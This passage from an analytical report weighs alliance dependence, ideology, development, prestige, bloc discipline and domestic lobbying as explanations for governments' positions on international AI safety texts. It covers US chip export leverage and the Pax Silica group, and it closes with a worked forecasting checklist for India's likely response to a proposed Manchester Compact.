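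Analysts can reduce the uncertainty by looking for changes under the same leader, whose general view of the national interest is less likely to have shifted. Canada changed its emphasis under Mark Carney, and Starmer's government retreated from its own manifesto. Analysts can also look for advice that stays the same when leaders change. Britain's safety institute has served three prime ministers, so if its assessments were stable while the country's position moved, the change came from the politicians rather than the experts.

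Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, a new test of whether material stakes explain their positions. The leaders and each country's chips and labs will be the same as in September. A change in chips or labs therefore won't explain any agreement on which incidents to report and how quickly. But if they agree only after Washington relaxes its chip controls, the bargain will look much more like the one that material stakes predict.

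## Alliances, access to technology and other rival explanations

A government can sign or refuse an AI safety text for reasons that have little to do with its own chips and labs, or with how dangerous it thinks AI is. It may want to please the United States, follow its bloc or protect an initiative of its own. These rival explanations are useful only if they predict something that a country's material stakes and beliefs about risk do not.

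| Rival explanation | What it predicts that holdings and beliefs do not |
|---|---|
| Dependence on Washington | A government changes its stance when Washington does, although its holdings and beliefs stay the same |
| Political ideology | The stance matches the governing party's view of international rules on other subjects |
| Level of development | Rich and poor countries with equally small holdings ask for different things |
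| Prestige | Hosts back their own texts and stay out of competing ones, however strict either is |
| Bloc discipline | Members with very different holdings take the same position at the same time |
| Lobbying | The government asks for what a domestic company wants, even if the company is tiny |

### Chips and models as leverage

Exporters need a US licence to ship the most advanced American-designed AI chips to many destinations. Washington can therefore reward a government with chips or make it wait for them.

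President Biden's Commerce Department tried to apply this power systematically through its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were each capped at roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. A country in this last group could double its cap by aligning its export controls and security rules with those of the United States.

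The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, complaining that it downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Washington then negotiated with countries one at a time, starting with the Gulf. The deal that promised the UAE up to 500,000 chips a year came days after the withdrawal. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42, an Emirati company, and as many for Humain, a Saudi one, if they met security and reporting requirements. Governments that could look up what they had to do to get more chips under the Diffusion rule now have to keep Washington satisfied from one approval to the next.

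Access to models is a newer and faster form of leverage than access to chips. The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models took effect immediately, whereas a country denied new chips can still use the ones it has already installed.

The material-stakes model can include this leverage as an extra cost, D, on the right-hand side. D is the chance that Washington would punish a signature, multiplied by the resulting loss. In the earlier example, a compute host supported mandatory testing once it put the risk of grave harm above 0.5%. If it also sees a 10% chance that signing would lose it chips worth 20, D is 2 and the threshold rises to 1.5%. If Washington wanted the signature, D would be negative and the threshold would fall, a reversal that the host's compute holdings alone could not produce.

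### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the US-led group for securing the supply of AI models, chips and minerals. Seven governments signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). They promised to cooperate on enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technologies, and to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the declaration as non-binding.

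| Date | Step | Who signed or joined |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| Early 2026 | New members | Qatar, UAE, India |
| June 2026 | New members | The EU, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and others |
| June 2026 | Joint statement on AI opportunity | 35 signatories |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | The founding seven, India, Qatar, UAE |

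The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean also reports complaints that the group is unfocused and leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

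The 35 signatories of the June statement said they wanted a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. But the full text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, does not reject testing or incident reporting, and it refers to "secure and trusted AI ecosystems". A government could sign it and still support mandatory testing three months later without contradicting itself.

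The San Francisco Declaration adds five working groups, including one on technology security. It mentions economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers but does not name China, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish that any had been spent. The UAE's yearly chip allowance would cost about $15 billion at $30,000 a chip, so licences are a far bigger inducement than the fund.

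### Do dependent countries follow Washington?

In the simplest version of this explanation, other governments copy the American decision. The table applies this version to the 12 other countries profiled earlier, leaving out Taiwan.

| Text | United States | How many of the 12 did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | 12 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Signed | 11 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | 1 |
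| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | 12 |
| September call, 2026 | Did not sign | 6 |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Did not sign | 7 |

Almost every country signed the three texts that Washington accepted, so those texts are little help in testing whether countries follow Washington. For the other three, assuming that each country copied Washington correctly predicts 14 of 36 decisions, while assuming that every country signed correctly predicts 22.

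The Diffusion rule allows a better test, because its list of 18 close partners came out 20 months before the September call. Seventeen of them are UN members, and nine of those signed the call. Of the other 175 UN members besides the United States, 11 signed. The governments that Washington trusted most were about eight times as likely as other governments to sign a text that the United States did not sign. Most of these partners are rich democracies, and several are neighbours of the organisers, so trust may not be the reason. A partner that is sure of its chip supply, and whose D in the model is therefore close to zero, also risks less by disagreeing with Washington.

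Governments with less secure access are the harder test. Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and came under renewed Iranian attack in November, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*. Its ambassador to Washington signed the June statement, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Bahrain then signed the September call and the Paris call. The UAE, which needs American approval for every large shipment of chips, signed the September call and then the San Francisco Declaration.

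Nine governments signed the San Francisco Declaration alongside the United States, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Australia, Singapore and the UAE had signed the September call, and Japan and Britain had signed the Paris call six days earlier. India, Israel, Qatar and South Korea had signed neither. Five of the nine had backed a safety text without Washington, and Washington still included them in the declaration.

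Washington does apply pressure, and some of it is on record. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, after talks involving US officials. In August 2025, President Trump publicly threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. A year later, the State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not also join China's rival framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," read the draft, as quoted in *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters, which broke the story, could not establish when Washington would send the letter.

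The August 2025 threat is the most relevant case, because a binding law on testing could count as an unfair digital rule. But none of these cases is about signing an international safety text, and a government's silence about the September call is not evidence that Washington pressured it.

Kazakhstan prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June and then China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries founded on 16 July, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, five weeks after the draft leaked, Kazakhstan also signed the call for mandatory testing. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. The material-stakes model predicts this behaviour for a country with minerals to sell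 and no lab to protect, and a government that depends on two rivals can have more freedom than one that depends on a single power.

Paraguay and Argentina seem to support the alliance explanation, but neither is a clear case. Paraguay, which has almost no AI compute, cast the only other vote against the UN's AI panel. It is close to the Trump administration, is the only South American country that recognises Taiwan, and has surplus hydropower to offer data centres. Any of these could have influenced its vote, and one vote is not enough to tell which did. Argentina joined Pax Silica in June, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), and its president argues against regulation much as American officials do, but it did not vote against the panel.

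### Ideology

Ideology explains Argentina's stance on UN work on AI better than obedience to the United States does. In September 2024, President Javier Milei's government dissociated itself from the UN's Pact for the Future, which included the Global Digital Compact and its plans for an AI panel and dialogue. The United States, then under President Biden, supported the pact, so Argentina was resisting UN work on AI before Washington was.

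The Trump administration also has an ideological case. According to Brussels Report, Jacob Helberg, the official who runs Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that the group would promote "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to the UN compact's "digital sovereignty". Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reports that he also called the group "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". But Pax Silica now has working groups and declarations, and it held two summits in its first seven months. The administration seems to object mainly to international bodies whose membership it does not choose, a position that also suits a country with a lead to protect.

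Left-right ideology predicts very little. Spain's Socialist prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and Germany's conservative chancellor, Friedrich Merz, both signed the September call, as did Finland's conservative prime minister and Norway's Labour one. A leader's attitude to the UN is a better clue than party, and an analyst can infer it from earlier votes on health, climate or migration.

### Level of development

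Estonia and Bangladesh both lack a leading lab and control no chokepoint, so their place in the compute supply chain predicts much the same stance for each. Yet Estonia signed the call for mandatory testing, while Bangladesh asked in its UN speech for skills, technology transfer and affordable access. Income explains this difference better than supply chain position does. A poorer government has more to gain from access, and often has nobody to follow talks on how to evaluate models.

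Income predicts strictness less well. Kenya and Moldova signed the September call, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris call, while many rich countries signed neither. Development is therefore most useful for forecasting a country's stance on access.

### Hosts and their own texts

Britain, France, India and South Korea have each hosted an AI summit, and Japan founded the Hiroshima process. None of these five signed the September call at launch, but six of the other eight profiled countries did.

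| | Signed the September call | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 0 | 5 |
| Others | 6 | 2 |

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02, compared with 0.10 for large holdings. A rule predicting that hosts refuse to sign and other countries sign is right about 11 countries, one more than the holdings rule. It is right about France, India and the Netherlands, which the holdings rule got wrong, but wrong about the United States and China.

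The result is suggestive, but the list of signatories was public before anyone thought of the rule, and the definition of a host is flexible. Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025. If that makes it a host, the p-value returns to 0.10. If China counts as a host because it founded its own AI organisation, the p-value falls to 0.005.

Concern for prestige can also be practical, since a host may lose influence if a new institution takes over, as with Japan and the Hiroshima process. A country's hosting record predicts which text it will prefer, rather than how strict a text it will accept. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit but refused to sign the Paris summit statement 15 months later.

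### Bloc discipline

EU members act together when they have agreed a common position beforehand, as they did for the Paris statement of 2025. They had none on the September call, and only eight of the 27 joined the Commission's president in signing it. Three members signed the Paris call. If bloc discipline had determined these decisions, almost all or almost none of the members would have signed each call.

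The Group of 77 has even less influence on signatures. Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE belong to it, and all five signed the September call, although the group had not taken it up. Blocs matter more in UN votes, where members negotiate as a group and a delegate without instructions can follow the bloc's line. Membership therefore adds little to a forecast unless the bloc has a written position on the text.

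### Lobbying by domestic labs

The best-documented case of lobbying comes from the last weeks of negotiation on the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build other products on. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI company then about seven months old, warned in public that the Act could kill the company. President Emmanuel Macron argued that Europe should not regulate more strictly than its competitors.

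Mistral was a small start-up, so material stakes alone would have made France a mild opponent at most. France acted on Mistral's requests and on what the company might become. Germany had a similarly promising company in Aleph Alpha. Italy had no lab of comparable prominence, so lobbying by a national champion does not explain its part in the paper.

Earlier the same month, the three governments had backed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. They could easily support that warning because the declaration imposed no costs on their companies. In December the EU agreed on binding duties anyway, with extra duties for the most powerful models and some exemptions for open ones. France won concessions but not its main demand, and it voted for the Act in February 2024.

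The Paris call of 2026 also contains wording that would please companies that publish open models. In it, developers acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards from published models, but they want to preserve "the benefits of open-weight development", in the version from the Government of the Netherlands. Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, which all publish open models, signed it. Matching wording is weak evidence that companies influenced the text. A company's written request dated before the draft, along with a record of its meetings with the negotiators, would be stronger evidence.

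In some countries, company lobbies are hardly distinct from the government. The UAE included G42 and two other technology companies in its official delegation to the June summit, Middle East AI News reported. The interests of these companies and the state are nearly the same, so an analyst should not count them as separate causes.

### Separating alliance from chip supply

Japan and South Korea are both chokepoint suppliers and treaty allies of the United States, so if they refuse a text, either fact could be the reason. Statistics are little help in separating the two, because there are hardly any chokepoint suppliers outside the American alliance system for comparison. China is one, but it differs from Japan and South Korea in almost every other way, and Taiwan does not take part in these talks.

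An analyst can instead look for proposals on which the two explanations disagree.

| Proposal | Material stakes predict | Alliance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing that leaves export licences alone, opposed by Washington | Support | Refusal |
| The same testing, backed by Washington | Support | Support |
| Tighter limits on selling chipmaking machines to China, requested by Washington | Reluctance | Support |
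| An international body that takes over export licensing, opposed by Washington | Refusal | Refusal |

Only the first and third rows can distinguish between them, and the third has already happened. After months of American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines in 2023, although their companies were selling heavily to China. Their alliance with the United States outweighed their commercial interests, though the two governments' own worries about China may also have contributed.

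The September call and the Paris call resemble the first row, although neither required as much as the rule in the model. The Netherlands signed both, Japan signed one and South Korea signed neither, so three of the six decisions fit each explanation. Among the profiled allies, two of the four without a chokepoint signed the September call (Germany and Canada, but not Britain or France), as did one of the three suppliers, the Netherlands. These numbers are too small to show that supplying chips makes an ally behave differently.

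A third method is to compare a country's stance before and after the United States changes its own. Japan and South Korea both followed the United States at Seoul in 2024, but in 2025 they signed the Paris statement that it refused to sign, even though their alliances with it were as strong as before.

Only something that Japan and South Korea do not share can explain the difference between them in November 2026. Japan wants to host a summit and had agreed with France in April to work together on risks from AI models. South Korea may have more to fear from Washington, because Samsung and SK hynix need American permission to send American tools to their chip factories in China. In August 2025 the Commerce Department revoked their standing permission, which it later replaced with yearly approvals. The idea that this dependence shapes South Korea's stance is only a hypothesis so far, but there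 would be good evidence for it if the country became more willing to sign safety texts after securing a long-term licence.

### A forecasting checklist, worked on India

The checklist below puts these causes in a usable order, with India's response to the Manchester Compact as the example. Britain plans to negotiate the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 can't adopt a text without India's consent, so a useful forecast must concern what India says beforehand. The question is whether, before the leaders meet, India will publicly support common standards and shared incident reporting (step 2 on the strictness scale).

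| Question | India |
|---|---|
| What exactly does the proposal require? | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks; no inspections so far |
| What did the government do last time? | Joined all four summit texts that score 1; signed neither of the two stricter texts of 2026 |
| What does it hold, and what does it plan to hold? | Foreign chips, no chokepoint or leading lab, several very large data centres announced |
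| What did it say about the danger before the proposal? | Its AI guidelines of November 2025 prefer "innovation over restraint" but recommend a national database of AI incidents |
| Does Washington oppose the text, and is there documented pressure? | Washington rejects global governance; no pressure on India over safety texts is on record |
| What does it depend on Washington for? | Chips and investment |
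| Does its bloc have a written position? | The Group of 77 wants inclusive rules and capacity-building |
| Does it have a text of its own to protect? | Yes, the New Delhi Declaration |
| Could an election change the government in time? | No national election is due before 2029 |
| Has a domestic company asked for something specific? | Check consultations and meeting records |
| Will it have a real chance to take part? | Yes, as a G20 member |

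India's ties with Washington grew quickly. India joined Pax Silica during the New Delhi summit in February (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). It signed the June statement (Deccan Chronicle, *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains*, 2026) and then the San Francisco Declaration, whose signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). But India has also resisted American pressure. It kept buying Russian oil for months after Washington doubled its tariffs on Indian goods to 50% in August 2025. India's dependence on the US should therefore not change the forecast until there is evidence of a specific demand from Washington.

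To turn the answers into a number, the analyst can start from India's record on stricter texts, which is none out of two. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for very small samples, adds one to the successes and two to the attempts. This gives 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. The adjustments after that are judgements, so the analyst should write down each one:

- add 15 points because India will help to draft the text, which it may not have done for the two it did not sign;
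- add 15 because its own guidelines already favour recording incidents;
- subtract 10 because its foreign minister defends each nation's right to shape its own AI.

The forecast is then 45%. If Britain made the independent checks compulsory, the strictness score would rise to 3 and the forecast should fall to perhaps 15%, because India would have to accept outside rules for models it still hopes to build.

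These numbers should rise quickly after a draft that builds on the New Delhi Declaration, an offer of affordable computing power or a serious AI incident in India. They should fall quickly after a reported American warning that linked chip licences to the compact, which would be the first direct evidence that the United States uses its technology to influence positions on AI safety.
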